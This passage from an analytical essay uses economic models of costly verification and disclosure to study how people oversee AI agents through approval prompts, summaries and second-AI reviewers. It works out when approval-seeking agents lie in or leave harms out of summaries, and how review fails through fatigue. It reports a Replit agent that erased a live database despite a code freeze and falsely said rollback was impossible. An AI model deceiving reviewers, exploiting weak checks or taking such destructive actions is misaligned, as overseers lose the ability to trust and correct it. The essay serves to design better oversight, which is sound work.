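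Easier inspection isn't always better for the reviewer, though. Suppose writing an informative summary subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff. When inspecting subtracts 0.28 from the reviewer's payoff, an informative summary raises the agent's approval rate from 70% to about 75%, so the agent writes one, and the reviewer averages 0.49. If inspecting subtracts only 0.25, the gain in approvals drops below 5 percentage points and the agent stops writing informative summaries. The reviewer then inspects everything and averages 0.45, and the agent also ends up slightly worse off.

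Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, found this effect in a richer model, where revealing more takes the sender more effort and checking is harder for some receivers than others. At some levels of effort, making checks easier leads the sender to disclose nothing. Receivers then check more often but end up less well informed, and everyone is worse off. Receivers in this model do check in equilibrium, since one public report can't suit people who differ in how hard they find checking. A team whose reviewers vary in skill and patience should expect the same.

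### Why the threat must be credible

The agent holds back only because it expects the reviewer to inspect otherwise. If she is too busy to inspect at all, her effective cost is above 0.8 and the bottom row of the table applies.

She also has to notice when the agent changes its rule. As we saw, an agent retrained on approvals may start recommending every unusual action, and her average payoff is −0.5 until she notices. If she never inspects, her only evidence of the change is the harm it causes. Ten spot checks would lower her total payoff by 2 and have a 97% chance of finding at least one harmful action after the change. But they would also have a 40% chance of finding one under the old rule, so she would need more checks to be sure that the agent had changed.

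The problem is worse if the agent decides what to write after learning the facts. Suppose it loses 1 when caught in a false reassurance, as much as it gains from an approval. If the reviewer inspects half of all reassuring summaries, lying has an expected value of zero, so a promise to inspect slightly more than half would keep the agent honest. Her average payoff on unusual actions would then be about 0.63. But once the agent is honest, each inspection lowers her payoff by 0.2 and finds nothing wrong, so she is tempted to skip it. If the agent expects her to skip inspections, it will lie again.

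Without a binding promise, the outcome falls in between. The agent lies about 12% of its harmful actions. A reassuring summary then leaves the reviewer 95% confident that the action is safe, which makes her indifferent about inspecting, and she inspects half of these summaries. Her average payoff is 0.55. If the agent faces no penalty for being caught, she has to inspect every reassuring summary and may average as little as 0.5.

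Economists call this the problem of auditing without commitment. *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit* considers an entrepreneur whose repayment depends on a return that only the entrepreneur can see. If the financier can't commit to an auditing strategy, the entrepreneur does best by misreporting some of the time. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, likewise found that a principal who can't commit has to tolerate some noncompliance, and that audits are more likely than with commitment.

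These papers build on the theory of costly state verification from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, a firm and another party agree in advance what the firm will pay and when it will be audited, but only the firm will see how well its project turns out. Under the best contract without random audits, the firm pays a fixed sum and isn't audited unless it reports that the project did badly. This resembles an ordinary bond, where creditors examine the books only when the firm defaults.

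In Townsend's model, an investor audits a firm that reports low earnings, because a firm that wants to pay the investor less would fake a low report. An AI agent seeking approval would instead fake a reassuring summary, so the reviewer should inspect the work when the summary is reassuring and accept admissions of harm without checking.

Townsend also showed that auditing at random can be better than auditing every low report, because the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest with fewer audits. How many are needed depends on the penalty. If our agent's penalty for getting caught were 9 instead of 1, inspecting just over a tenth of reassuring summaries would be enough, and the reviewer's average would rise to almost 0.69. She would have to keep inspecting even after a long run of honest summaries.

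### The cost of reading the summary itself

Reading the summary also takes effort. Suppose that effort is a loss of 0.1 to the reviewer, and she cannot open the record. Under the agent's best rule for unusual actions, summaries are worth exactly 0 to her, so she would reject those actions without reading. To get her to read, the agent has to make its summaries worth 0.1, which it can do by recommending half of the harmful actions instead of 58%. Its approval rate falls from 87.5% to 85%, and she still gains nothing overall, because the effort of reading offsets what the summaries are worth to her.

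If the effort of reading lowers her payoff by only 0.01, the agent needs to leave her a gain of only 0.01, so an easier summary can also be less informative. Matysková and Montes describe a similar finding by Wei (2020), in whose model the receiver needs effort to process information. When this takes little effort, the receiver will process almost anything, and the sender tells her very little of use.

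For routine actions, the reviewer saves effort by approving them without reading the summary, which also suits the agent. Neither has a reason to change this while the share of harmful actions stays low.

### When the action itself is in view

Other models leave out the summary. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, a fixed policy generates the proposed action, and the agent chooses only whether to act or ask. The human must decide when to oversee, and when she does, she can replace the proposed action or shut the agent down.

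In one simulation, an agent's usual route crosses a grid containing lava. The human doesn't know the agent's goal and can only pick a random move that avoids immediate danger. The two learned separately, but the agent came to ask near the lava and the human came to oversee there. The agent still reached its goal without a safety violation. In a more realistic test, language models played both roles in tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, and training them reduced violations. This outcome depends on the two sides having largely the same incentives.

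In Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, the AI and the human both see the proposed action, but only the AI knows whether it is harmful, and only the human knows how much she cares about each possible outcome. One example is a coding agent that discovers a hidden bug and then proposes to restructure a login system in a way that would expose it. The person in charge can read the proposal without learning about the bug.

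In the paper's numerical example, the action is worth 430 to the human if it is safe and −840 if it is harmful, and it is harmful with probability 0.3. Its expected value is 49, so she lets it go ahead. If she would do the same after a request for oversight, the agent gains nothing by asking, and the harmful action goes ahead even though both would rather stop it. If both understand that the agent asks only when it knows of danger, the request alone is enough for her to stop the action.

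An approval prompt that appears before every command can't serve as this warning. Suppose the actions are routine and each inspection takes 0.2 off the reviewer's score. If the agent asks about every action and its summaries contain nothing useful, she does best by inspecting them all, and averages 0.7. If it instead asks about every harmful action but only a fifth of the safe ones, it makes requests for 28% of actions, and 36% of those requests concern harmful ones. She then inspects every request, lets everything else through and averages 0.84. This improvement depends on the agent identifying harmful actions and sharing her goal of stopping them, as Tong's agent does, whereas an agent whose only goal was approval would ask about the safe actions.

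### How people read silence

Earlier we saw that withholding unfavorable information fails only if readers treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game between senders who held private information and receivers who had to act on it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they had repeated feedback.

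The senders' expectations of what receivers would do were accurate on average, and how much the senders withheld was closely related to those expectations. Unraveling stopped in the same situation in the earlier example with five quality levels.

Some of the harm AI agents do stays hidden, so reviewers don't always get feedback on what they missed. A reviewer who starts out not sceptical enough about what a summary leaves out may therefore not become so through practice.

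### What happens at the approval prompt

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of the commands were safe, the reviewer in our example would average 0.85 even by approving every one unread. We can't tell from the approval rate whether people refuse the right 3%.

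Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, which the next sections cover, blocked 89% of the same commands.

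These testers had the command itself on the screen, so they didn't have to infer the danger from a summary or look for it in a log. Showing people the record is therefore not enough to make them read it.

If real reviewers caught 13.6% of harmful actions and approved everything else, they would average 0.55 on routine actions, barely more than the 0.5 they would get without looking. On unusual actions they would average −0.34 and would do better to reject everything. To break even on unusual actions, they would have to catch 5/12 (about 42%) of the harmful ones, which is also the share of honest agents they needed under cheap talk.

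The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but learning that most commands are safe would have a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer starts as confident as someone who has seen nine safe commands and one harmful one. After ten more safe commands, she thinks the next one is 95% likely to be safe, and with an inspection cost of 0.2 she stops checking. After fifty, she puts the likelihood at 98%, and a check is worth making only if the inspection cost is below about 0.07. The inspection cost of glancing at a line of text should be lower than that, so fatigue or habit is the more plausible reason for missing a command whose text showed it was dangerous.

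The study comes from the product's maker, which used it to justify making automatic review the default. The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users. On the other hand, the test commands were clearly dangerous, and real dangerous commands can be much harder to recognise. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that the automatic reviewer would still have missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resistance to planted instructions.

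Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and users who choose manual approval may be doing different work from those who choose auto mode. Many users also let some commands run without review. About 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

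People treat plans very differently from prompts and reject 39% of them. Plans arrive less often, and sending one back wastes little effort because the agent hasn't done the work yet. These rejections may have more to do with taste than with safety, since a user can dislike a safe plan. Still, they show that users will read a proposal and object to it when they have a real choice.

### The case for keeping human approval

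Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user must pursue her own goal while judging a fast stream of plans, tool calls and explanations. She tires, starts to rely on shortcuts and eventually loses practice at the work she is meant to judge. The paper cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. As the previous section showed, an agent's report can resemble its plan even when the agent has abandoned that plan.

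Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop like the one described earlier, in which developers retrain agents on reviewers' approvals. In their version, reviewers' habits also get worse, because a tired reviewer may approve any summary that sounds confident.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. The tester study is consistent with people losing attention within a session, but it can't show that they lose skill over months. The paper's case for skill loss relies largely on research into other kinds of automation, early findings about people who write with chatbots, and users' own accounts. The paper presents the feedback loop as a possibility.

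The paper argues that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will handle agents, because a search engine returns pages to evaluate, whereas an agent requests authority to act. It supports calls for better logs and explanations, but argues that a tired reviewer won't use them well. It also argues against relying on better training to make oversight unnecessary, because training on the preferences of inattentive raters would reward the wrong things.

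The paper recommends that developers and employers support human review instead of abandoning it. A reviewer could, for example, record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or take breaks and rotate between tasks. The person who approves an action should not benefit from approving it. Employers could also measure whether review times stay flat as the work gets more complex, although the paper acknowledges that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

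Another of their proposals, planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, bears directly on the credibility problem. If 98% of an agent's commands are safe, a reviewer with an inspection cost of 0.2 has no reason to check. If her employer replaces 5% of prompts with planted errors and makes missing one as costly to her as missing a real one, then only 93% of the prompts she sees are safe, and checking becomes worthwhile for her. At these stakes, each check costs the employer 0.2 and prevents an average loss of 0.08, so planting errors makes sense only if the checks also keep the agent from becoming less honest.

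The same arithmetic shows where human attention is worth paying for. If a harmful approval costs *L*, inspecting is better than approving unread when

*c* < *L* × (1 − *μ*).

For an action that is 99% safe, the right-hand side is 0.04 when *L* is 4 and 0.99 when *L* is 99. A reviewer with an inspection cost of 0.2 should let the action through when *L* is 4 and inspect it when *L* is 99.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends much the same. According to the report, people cannot approve every action in long chains of work, so it proposes human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Approval requirements can relax as an agent proves reliable. The economics paper *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* finds a similar arrangement optimal for a principal whose better-informed agent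 always wants to go further than she would like. If audits are cheap enough, the agent may do anything up to a threshold and must request an audit to go beyond it.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its tester study offers little support for having a person check every prompt as well as the automatic reviewer, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer let through. The better argument for human approval is that the user knows things the record doesn't contain. A user who says "cancel my job" knows which job she means, so if the agent asks her which one, instead of showing her another command to approve, she can answer without inspecting anything.

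## Which facts must be checkable, and by whom

A user needs no evidence to say which job she meant, but for most other facts a reviewer depends on what the agent can prove. The models so far imply five requirements an agent's summary must meet to give her the information she needs.

| Requirement | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| With a safe action, the agent can show something that it couldn't show with a harmful one | Safety depends on whether a colleague still wants a branch, and no log records that |
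| The reviewer can find out whether the agent has this proof | The agent ran the tests in a session she can't see |
| She knows every fact that would change her decision | She doesn't know that a command also erases old backups |
| She rejects summaries that leave any of these facts unproved, and the agent expects her to | She approves a routine action described only as "This updates the build settings" |
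| The software runs exactly what she approved | She approves `npm test`, and the agent then edits the script that this command runs |

The reviewer gets the full-information payoffs of 0.7 on unusual actions and 0.9 on routine ones if all five conditions hold and every agent with a safe action has the proof. If any of the five fails, she may do no better than if she had ignored the summary.

### Showing all the evidence at once

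An agent can often prove only some of what it knows. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, represented this by letting the true facts limit what an agent can claim. They asked when the revelation principle still holds. Under this principle, a reviewer who can achieve a result with some approval rule can also achieve it by asking the agent for the facts and using a rule that gives it no reason to lie.

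Suppose tests exercise 70%, 80% or 90% of an agent's new code, and the agent can exaggerate by one step without getting caught. The reviewer wants to approve code if tests exercise 80% or more of it. If she approves reports of 80%, an agent at 70% will report 80%. If she approves only reports of 90%, she gets the decisions she wants, because an agent at 70% can claim no more than 80%, while an agent at 80% can claim 90%. But this works only if the agent at 80% lies, since she would refuse an honest agent with the same code.

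The principle fails here because an agent can tell small lies but not large ones. An agent at 70% can pass for one at 80%, and an agent at 80% can pass for one at 90%, but an agent at 70% can't pass for one at 90%. Green and Laffont's "nested range condition" excludes such cases by requiring that any agent that can pass for another can also make every claim the other could make.

*Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) connects this condition to documents. Suppose an action is safe only if its backup restores correctly and its tests pass, and the approval form accepts one attachment. An agent with a log of each result can attach only one, and an agent that has only that log could attach it too. The reviewer can't approve the safe action on that evidence without also approving a harmful action submitted with the same log. If the form accepted two attachments, only an agent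 with a safe action could supply both logs.

Bull and Watson call evidence normal if each agent can present something that proves as much as all its evidence together. Evidence is therefore normal if every agent can attach everything it has. Lipman and Seppi (1995) used essentially the same condition in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*. Titova and Zhang note that their model satisfies it because the sender can make any true statement. The earlier results on verifiable disclosure therefore assume that evidence is normal.

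With normal evidence, the agent also doesn't have to guess what the reviewer cares about. An agent that has both the backup log and the test log can attach both, but if it had room for only one, it would need to know whether the reviewer insists on backups or on tests. The summary can stay short as long as the rest of the evidence is attached.

Lipman and Seppi mainly studied decision makers who hear from several informed speakers. They found that such a decision maker needs surprisingly little proof if she knows the speakers want different things. A reviewer who hears from only one agent has to get the proof from that agent or from the record.

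### Claims that nothing else happened

An agent can prove that it changed a file by pointing to the change. Proving that it changed nothing else is much harder, because it can't point to the absence of other changes. Bull and Watson give the example of someone who may have found a rare coin on an archaeological expedition. He can prove he has the coin by showing it, but if he doesn't have it, he has nothing to show, and no court can search every place where he might have hidden it.

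A complete record can prove the agent's claim that it changed nothing else, because any change missing from the record didn't happen. Version control software compares every file it tracks with the earlier version, so it can prove that no other tracked file changed, but it doesn't cover emails, database rows or settings on another machine. To support the claim, a record has to cover every channel through which the agent can act and every session in which it worked, and the agent must be unable to edit it.

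How much a gap in the log matters depends on how bad it would be to approve harmful work. Suppose finished work is safe with probability 0.7, any harm comes from a side effect, and the log captures nine in ten such side effects. After a clean log, the work is safe with probability 0.7/0.73, or about 0.96. If the reviewer's payoff is 1 for approving safe work, −4 for approving harmful work and 0 for rejecting, she approves after a clean log and rejects otherwise, averaging 0.7 − 0.03 × 4 = 0.58. If the payoff for approving harmful work were −99 instead, she would approve only when the probability of safety exceeded 0.99, so she would reject the work even after a clean log.

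### When she can check only one fact

Even with a complete record, a reviewer may have time to check only one fact. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study which fact a listener in this position should check before deciding. The speaker always wants a yes and can say anything, including lies, without penalty.

In this version, there are three possible safeguards: a tested backup, a trial run on a copy, and a staged rollout that reaches few users at first. A routine action is safe if at least two are in place. Exactly two are in place in 75% of proposals, split equally among the three possible pairs, and all three are in place in 15%. The remaining 10% are harmful because they have only one safeguard, and each of the three is equally common among them.

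| Reviewer's rule | Share of harmful actions approved | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without checking | 100% | 0.50 |
| Check whichever safeguard the agent offers | 100% | 0.50 |
| Do the same, but accept only a backup or a trial run | 67% | 0.63 |
| Have the agent name two safeguards, then check one of them at random | 50% | 0.70 |
| Check both of the safeguards it names | 0% | 0.90 |

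Checking the safeguard the agent offers is useless, because even a harmful action has one real safeguard that the agent can offer. Under the random rule, an agent proposing a harmful action has to name one safeguard that doesn't exist, and the reviewer discovers this half the time. If she always checked the first safeguard named, the agent would put the real one first and she would be back at 0.5.

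No rule with a single check does better in this example. Suppose an agent truthfully names a backup and a trial run, its only two safeguards. If the reviewer refuses, she makes a mistake. If she checks one of the two, an agent with only that safeguard could have made the same claim and won approval. However she responds, her chances of a mistake with these three agents (one with both safeguards, one with only the backup and one with only the trial run) add up to at least one. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. Applied to each pair of safeguards, it means that a reviewer who never refuses a safe action must approve at least half of the harmful ones. Refusing some safe actions to catch more harmful ones would lower her average here.

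Sometimes checking a fact is useful only after the agent has committed to a claim. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. A reviewer faces the same problem when an agent copies data between two databases, which is harmful if the source and the target are the same, and she can look up only one address. Suppose there are ten possible addresses for each and all combinations are equally likely. Looking up one address doesn't help her tell whether the two match. But if the agent must first state both, and she then checks one at random, she catches half of the matching pairs and errs in 5% of cases. The best rule without randomness errs in 9%, only slightly better than approving everything, which errs in 10%.

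Random checks don't always help. Suppose an action has two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the reviewer wants to approve it if they add up to at least 1, but she can check only one. Her best rule is to approve if the agent can show her a score of at least 2/3, which leaves her wrong a sixth of the time. If she ignored the agent and always checked the same score, she would be wrong a quarter of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a fixed standard like the 2/3 rule is optimal for a broad class of problems in which a higher score always favors approval.

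Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested a game of this second kind, with two numbers from 1 to 9 that had to total at least 11. In theory, receivers can do equally well whether they or the senders choose which number to reveal. In the laboratory, receivers' earnings didn't differ significantly between the two versions, though they fell short of the theoretical best in both. Senders usually exaggerated their weaker number. So it is worth insisting that the reviewer choose the check when one strong fact proves little, as with the three safeguards, but not in every case.

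### When a promise adds nothing

With the three safeguards, a reviewer who announces a checking rule has no reason to abandon it once she has read the summary. If agents with harmful actions pick the false safeguard at random, she is indifferent about which of the two to check, and after a successful check she is about 95% confident that the action is safe. She will check as long as doing so lowers her payoff by less than 0.2. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with two facts and a free check, there is always an optimal rule that she would be willing to follow without having promised to.

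In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) reach a similar conclusion for agents that can present all their evidence. In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average, a quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean pays 90 to professors who show good evidence and 50 to those who show none. To get the bad evidence revealed, he would have to promise at least as much for showing it as for showing nothing, but he wants the information so that he can pay those professors less.

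The reviewer also can't create a duty to disclose by promising approvals, though such a duty would have helped her in the missing-evidence model. An agent will admit that its action is harmful only if she approves actions it admits are harmful at least as often as actions it stays silent about. A developer can avoid this problem with a reward separate from approval, such as the grade for honest confessions.

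Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to several agents, such as departments competing for one post, and prove that random decisions don't help there. Randomness helps the listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's model because he can see only one fact, whereas these agents can present all their evidence.

Hart and colleagues' result depends on every agent wanting as high a reward as possible, regardless of what it knows. Suppose instead that professors with bad evidence wanted a salary as close as possible to 50. The dean could then promise 70 for silence and 30 for bad evidence, and these professors would be willing to reveal their evidence because 30 and 70 are equally close to 50. He would have to keep his promise to pay the silent professors 70, even though he would now know they are worth 60.

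These theorems compare what the reviewer gets by making a promise with what she gets in a good equilibrium, but she may be in a bad one, such as one where she accepts vague summaries of routine actions. Hart and colleagues exclude bad equilibria by assuming that agents lean toward the truth. Without that assumption, a promise to reject vague summaries can move agents to the better equilibrium, where she will want to keep the promise anyway. Commitment is also still useful when checks take effort and the agent faces a penalty for lying, as in the earlier inspection example.

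### Building the requirements into an approval request

A project can meet the third and fourth requirements by giving agents a form and having software return incomplete ones. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agent systems, describes an agent that asks to publish a make-up quiz. The request lists the course, the quiz, the students, the opening and closing times, and a digest of the questions (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does). It also lists preconditions, such as that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. By the slides' standard, "Approve deployment" is too vague to count as a request.

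Each field should also specify what counts as proof. Escudé showed that an agent that chooses its own tests will pick a lenient one if passing it is enough, so the form should name a conclusive test where one exists.

Required fields lead the reviewer to refuse some safe actions, as in the missing-evidence model. If the agent fails to find proof 5% of the time for each of the twelve kinds of harm, even when that harm is absent, and the form requires all twelve proofs, only 54% of safe actions get through. The form is still worthwhile for unusual actions, because the reviewer averages 0.38 instead of 0. For routine actions with the same twelve kinds of harm, she averages 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 she would get with no form. She does best on these by requiring four or five of the fields, which gives her 0.52. A long form therefore makes sense for unusual or dangerous actions and is mostly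 a nuisance for the rest, unless an agent that lacks a proof can go and get it.

Linking each claim to a log entry makes it quicker to check. "All tests pass" would link to the test run, and software could confirm that the run exists and came after the last code change. As the inspection examples showed, making checks easier can help the reviewer even when she never does them.

But a link proves only that the entry exists. The agent that called a new fix "deployed and healthy" could have linked to a real health check of the old version. Someone still has to compare the claim with the entry, or run a detector like the one built for unfaithful reports. Links also don't reveal omissions, because an omitted fact has no claim to attach a link to. To catch those, the software has to list log entries that no claim mentions. In a session with 59 actions and four claims, that list would be long, so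 it should be limited to deletions, messages sent and other actions with consequences outside the session.

The software can wait until the agent has completed every field, then pick some at random for the reviewer to check. As the ten-checks example showed, she learns much more from a random selection than from results the agent picks. The software should make the selection rather than the reviewer, because the agent could easily learn her habits. The checks take time, and a partial check will still miss some harmful actions.

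The fifth requirement is that each approval be tied to exact content. In the UT Austin design, an approval contains the request's digest and the approver's name, works once, and expires after fifteen minutes. Just before running the action, the software checks that the digest and preconditions still hold. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request. Afterwards it writes a receipt of what happened, so that the agent's account isn't the only record.

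The slides illustrate this need with an agent on Replit, a coding platform, that erased a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The lost records covered about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Nobody had seen the exact database change before it ran. The agent also reported that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked.

Less dramatic changes between approval and execution also matter. Suppose the reviewer approves actions that are 95% likely to be safe, but one action in five changes before it runs, and a changed action is only 70% likely to be safe. The actions that run are then 90% likely to be safe, and her average payoff per approval falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If three in five changed, the payoff would fall to 0.

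Exact approvals are a burden on a busy project, where the code may change every few minutes. Each change voids the approval and produces another prompt, and in Anthropic's tester study, people caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen. It helps to tie the approval only to what matters for safety. Permission to delete a branch should lapse if someone adds work to that branch, but needn't lapse if someone edits a different one. The approval also has to cover any script the command runs, so a standing approval for a type of command is too loose.

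### What stays uncheckable

When a reviewer approves a plan, the agent hasn't written the content yet, so her approval can't specify the exact content. She can instead set limits, such as which files and accounts the agent may touch, and have the software enforce them. She still can't verify that the agent will act well within those limits.

Other future effects cannot be proven in advance either. A trial run shows what a database change did to a copy last night, but the live database may be larger, busier or different in some way nobody noticed. Rechecking preconditions helps with part of this. No one can prove in the morning that no student will have started the quiz by the afternoon, but the software can check in the afternoon, just before it publishes. The effects after publication can still only be predicted, and a tested backup can limit the loss if the prediction is wrong.

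The purpose of an action is uncheckable in a different way. In the "cancel my job" case, the log can show what the user typed and how the agent chose a job, but not whether it chose the one she meant. A reviewer other than the user would still have to ask her which job she meant, even after checking every entry.

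## A summary written by someone other than the agent

Most reviewers don't have time to check a record entry by entry. Instead, a colleague, or more often a second AI system, can read the record and describe the proposed action, and the reviewer decides from that description. This is an independent summary, though what its author (the summariser) reads, what it is rewarded for and which mistakes it makes can still depend on the agent.

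### Three ways to depend on the agent

A summariser that reads the agent's account may repeat it. In the earlier branch example, the agent could write "Delete 40 old branches, 95% of them merged". A summariser that starts from this sentence may repeat the percentage without mentioning the colleague whose unmerged work would be deleted. If it starts from the list of branches instead, it has no percentage to copy.

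A summariser that reads only the record can lose the benefit of doing so if its developer rewards it when reviewers approve actions, because it then has the same incentive as the agent to make actions sound safe. The developer can avoid this by rewarding the summariser for warnings that turn out to be right.

The summariser may also make the same mistakes as the agent. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy will honestly describe its action as safe, and a summariser built on the same model may misread the log in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. The models were answering test questions, so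 this is only indirect evidence about missed dangers, but it suggests that a better summariser's errors won't necessarily be more independent of the agent's.

Suppose an honest agent misses a third of harmful routine actions and reports the rest, so the reviewer averages 0.77. She adds a summariser that flags 80% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones, and she rejects any action that either of them flags. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss one harmful action in fifteen and her average rises to 0.83. If the summariser misses only actions that the agent also misses, together they miss one in five and her average is 0.775, barely higher than without the summariser.

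### What the summary is worth

Now return to an agent that cares only about approval and admits nothing. With the same summariser, the reviewer rejects flagged routine actions and approves the others. She averages

0.9 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.775,

compared with 0.5 when she had only the agent's summary. If the summariser repeats the agent's framing half the time, it flags only 40% of harmful actions. Assuming it still flags 5% of safe ones, her average falls to 0.615.

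| Harmful actions flagged | Routine action: posterior if not flagged | Routine action: payoff | Unusual action: posterior if not flagged | Unusual action: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summariser | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.615 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.775 | 0.92 | 0.425 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.855 | 1 | 0.665 |

Losing independence reduces the summariser's usefulness more when actions are unusual. If it flags 40% of harmful actions, an unflagged action is 79% likely to be safe. That is just under the reviewer's threshold of 80%, so she still rejects everything. The summariser has to flag about 45% of harmful actions before it helps her.

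### Why the agent still leaves things out

A good summariser doesn't make the agent more candid. An agent that admits its action is harmful gets 0, because the reviewer rejects the action. An agent that leaves the harm out gets 1 if the summariser misses it and 0 if the summariser catches it. If the summariser catches the harm with probability *d*, the agent that leaves it out gets 1 − *d* on average, which is more than 0 unless detection is perfect.

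Admission becomes the better choice only if the agent loses something when an omission comes to light. Call this penalty *F*. Withholding then stops paying when

(1 − *d*) × 1 − *d* × *F* ≤ 0, or *F* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*.

At a detection rate of 0.8, a penalty of 0.25 is enough to keep the agent honest. If the summariser copies the agent's framing half the time, the detection rate falls to 0.4 and the penalty has to be six times as large, at 1.5, which is more than the value of an approval.

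With two accounts of the same action, a developer can compare them during training and penalise the agent for what it left out. Unlike the earlier penalty for false statements, this one can deter selective framing. It should apply only to facts that would have changed the decision, or the agent will learn to list everything. Someone should also confirm each flag before the developer applies the penalty, since one safe action in twenty gets flagged by mistake. If the penalty covers only facts the agent demonstrably knew, the agent can avoid it by not looking, so extending it to facts the agent could easily have found out gives the agent a reason to check.

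In practice, agents lose little when an action is refused. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell the agent why the automatic reviewer refused and let it try something else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. Suppose such an alternative is worth 0.5 to the agent and is available whether it admits the harm or gets caught. The agent still does better by withholding the harm, since it risks nothing by trying, but the penalty needed to deter it is only half as large as it would be without the alternative. Both systems have a limit on refusals that could act as a mild penalty. Anthropic's returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and OpenAI's interrupts the agent after three in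 a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

### When a second source makes the agent say less

Adding a source of information can change what the agent discloses. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study senders who may have evidence, which they can hide but can't falsify. Each sender's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the receiver's belief, and the senders' pieces of evidence are independent given the truth. A second source leads a sender to disclose less if the sender loses something by disclosing, and more if the sender loses something by concealing.

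The result depends on a silent sender expecting the other source's information, on average, to move the receiver toward the sender's own belief. If disclosure takes effort, a sender who is just willing to disclose has better news than the receiver would infer from silence. That sender can skip the effort and hope that the other source reports the good news.

The earlier example of costly proof shows how strong this can be. There, quality lies between 1 and 5, proof costs 0.5, and an agent on its own stays silent if its quality is below 2. Now add a summariser that discovers the quality with probability *r*, whatever it is. An agent at the cut-off *t* gets *t* − 0.5 from proof and *r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × (1 + *t*)/2 from silence. These are equal when

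*t* = 1 + 1/(1 − *r*).

If the summariser succeeds half the time, the cut-off rises from 2 to 3, and the share of agents that stay silent rises from a quarter to a half. The reviewer's average squared error rises from 0.021 to 0.083, so the summariser leaves her worse informed. Once it succeeds three times in four, no agent proves anything. It would have to succeed more than 98% of the time to leave her better informed than the agents alone did.

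In an example from Kartik and colleagues, the receiver's expected loss rises from 0.1864 with one strategic sender to 0.19 with two. Slightly raising the cost of disclosure can bring the loss back to 0.1864, because one sender can then no longer leave the work to the other.

The same thing can happen in the approval game. Suppose proving that an unusual action is safe lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1. Without a summariser, the reviewer rejects anything unproved, so agents with safe actions provide proof and she earns 0.7. The 80% summariser leaves a safe action unflagged 95% of the time. If she approves whatever it doesn't flag, an agent with a safe action expects 0.95 without proof and 0.9 with it, so agents stop providing proof and her payoff drops to 0.425. In effect, a clean report makes an unusual action routine, so a vague summary is enough to get it approved. She can prevent this by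 demanding the agent's proof even when the summariser flags nothing.

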